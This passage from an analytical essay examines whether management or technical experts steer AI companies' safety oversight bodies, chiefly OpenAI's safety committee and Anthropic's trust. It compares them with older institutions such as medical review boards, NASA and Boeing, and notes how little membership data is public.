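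But a critic who joins a board starts to depend on the chief executive for information and cooperation, and may become milder without noticing. Coles and colleagues found weaker oversight on boards with more newcomers, even when stock exchange rules forced American companies to appoint independent directors in 2002. A company might also appoint a critic because his presence reassures the public. What Christiano wrote before his first meeting is therefore weaker evidence than what he does when management wants to release something he thinks is unsafe, and by December he had served for only three months.

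The standard measure is no use at Anthropic because Amodei has run the company since before the trust existed, so every trustee has always counted as co-opted. A better measure is the fraction of trustees whom Anthropic's board chose, which fell from 100% to 25%. By this measure, the trust became more independent in the same years that it lost its only AI safety researcher. The measure probably overstates the improvement, because the trustees choose new members in consultation with the company, as Anthropic said when Fontaine joined.

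### Influence without a vote

Experts may steer a committee's decisions without holding any seats, because a member with no training in AI has to ask someone what a test result means. Company leaders brief OpenAI's committee on test results, and in 2024 OpenAI also promised the committee's members regular contact with the safety and security teams.

Suppose a new model completes 45% of the tasks in a test of dangerous biological skills, and the company's limit is 50%. The evaluator could truthfully report either that the model is below the limit or that it would probably exceed the limit with better prompting. A lawyer or a retired general on the committee would find it hard to tell which summary was fairer, so the evaluator's choice might in practice decide the matter before the meeting.

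Evaluators work for the executives who want to release the model. If a committee always accepts the evaluators' summary, those experts may control the committee, or the executives may control it through them. The two possibilities look the same unless the evaluators and executives disagree.

The committee's papers could show whether technical experts or management steered its decisions. If, for example, the evaluators and executives made the same recommendation on 17 of 20 releases, only the other three would show who had influence. If the committee sided with the evaluators on those three, the experts would have real influence, and if it sided with the executives, management would. The votes of individual members would also help, because generalists who always voted with Kolter and Christiano would be leaving the judgement to them.

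No public record allows this comparison, and OpenAI has published no minutes. Kolter's testimony comes closest, but he did not say whether the safety staff had wanted the two delays, whether he had found the problems himself, or whether a generalist had asked an awkward question.

Counting seats may also understate Kolter's influence. He chairs the committee, and Fortune noted that California's agreement with OpenAI names only him and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. One specialist among four members could lead most discussions if he prepares for them and the others rely on him. On medical review boards, the members who studied the file beforehand did much of the talking.

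The evidence about staff is mixed. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI employees judged that they did not need to stop the test. Technical staff apparently made this safety decision without the committee. So even if experts do run safety in practice, they won't necessarily be cautious.

Staff have also tried to influence OpenAI openly. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn, mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier that 394 employees signed. Altman said in September that he agreed with the need to pace the frontier, and OpenAI paused some of its work that month. The petition may have contributed to the pause, though the company had other reasons. In their letter to the committee, the three researchers wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". If they are right, the committee depends heavily on people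 whom management can dismiss.

It is disputed whether one of the committee's main sources still exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In May, Kolter had listed preparedness in court as one of the company's safety teams. If outsiders can't establish whether the team exists, they are unlikely to be able to measure its influence on the committee.

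Bonta's lawsuit describes nearly the opposite of expert control. ITPro quotes him as saying that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is his claim, and the court has not yet decided the case.

### The older cases side by side

| Body | Who gained or held control | Over how long | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Social Democratic Party | Full-time officials | Decades before 1911 | Members elected their leaders |
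| American printers' union | No group permanently | Several decades | Two parties, and defeated officers could return to their trade |
| Eroski's governing council | Managers, in the workers' seats | About 10 years | Elected seats for workers |
| 683 wikis | Early administrators | Usually under 4 years | Anyone could join |
| American universities | Professors over teaching, administrators over money | 50 years | Faculty senates and, in places, unions |
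| Medical review boards | Scientists, probably from the start | About 50 years | A legal veto, with at least one outsider and one non-scientist |
| Animal research committees | Animal researchers | 27 years, with no sign of when it began | A legal veto, with at least one outsider |
| Large American companies' boards | Chief executives, as directors changed | One chief executive's time in office | A majority of independent directors |
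| NASA's safety offices | Managers of the Shuttle programme | 17 years between accidents | A new safety office at headquarters |
| Boeing's certifying staff | Boeing's managers, at least in part | 7 years | A legal duty to the regulator |
| OpenAI's committee | Outsiders hold every seat, but who steers is unknown | 2½ years | Terms that California can enforce |
| Anthropic's trust | Generalists | 3 years | Trustees choose their successors |
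| Google DeepMind's three internal bodies | Executives, from the start | No change to observe | None publicly known |

Technical specialists clearly hold control in two of the ten older cases, the medical and animal research committees. In both, a profession reviews its own members' work, and specialists may have been in charge from the beginning, so neither case shows experts gaining control over time.

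The universities are the best evidence that experts gain control gradually, but even there they did not gain control over money. The party officials Michels described also owed their control partly to knowledge, but they became experts only on the job.

Managers or chief executives gained influence at Eroski, NASA and Boeing and on many company boards. Experts were present in each case, but their knowledge did not prevent this. On this evidence, a safety committee is more likely to come under the influence of management than of its technical staff, although much of what is known about NASA and Boeing comes from inquiries after fatal accidents.

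The older bodies also had more time to change. If OpenAI's committee were drifting towards management as slowly as Eroski's council did, its membership list would probably look much as it does now.

The safeguards in the table worked less well than their designers hoped. The legal safeguards did more to protect a body's powers than to keep outsiders on it, and California's terms for OpenAI's committee have the same weakness.

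### How little data there is

These shares come from two bodies on which only 20 people have ever served. One new member can change the share on a committee of five by up to 20 percentage points. The two histories also aren't independent, because Christiano's career changes caused both the fall in the trust's share to zero and the recent rise in the committee's.

Companies announce appointments more readily than departures, so these tables would still count a member who stopped attending in 2025. They would also count a member who attends but never reads the papers. For many other bodies, shares cannot be computed. Google, for example, has named the leaders of two DeepMind councils but not their full membership.

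The worst gap in the membership records concerns bodies that no longer exist. Google's 2019 council had two AI researchers among its eight members, but it lasted nine days. DeepMind's first ethics board lasted much longer, and the public never learned who all its members were or who replaced whom. There is also no public list of members for the board through which Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed new models. If companies tend to close the bodies that give them trouble, counting only the survivors will make the whole group look calmer and more stable than it was.
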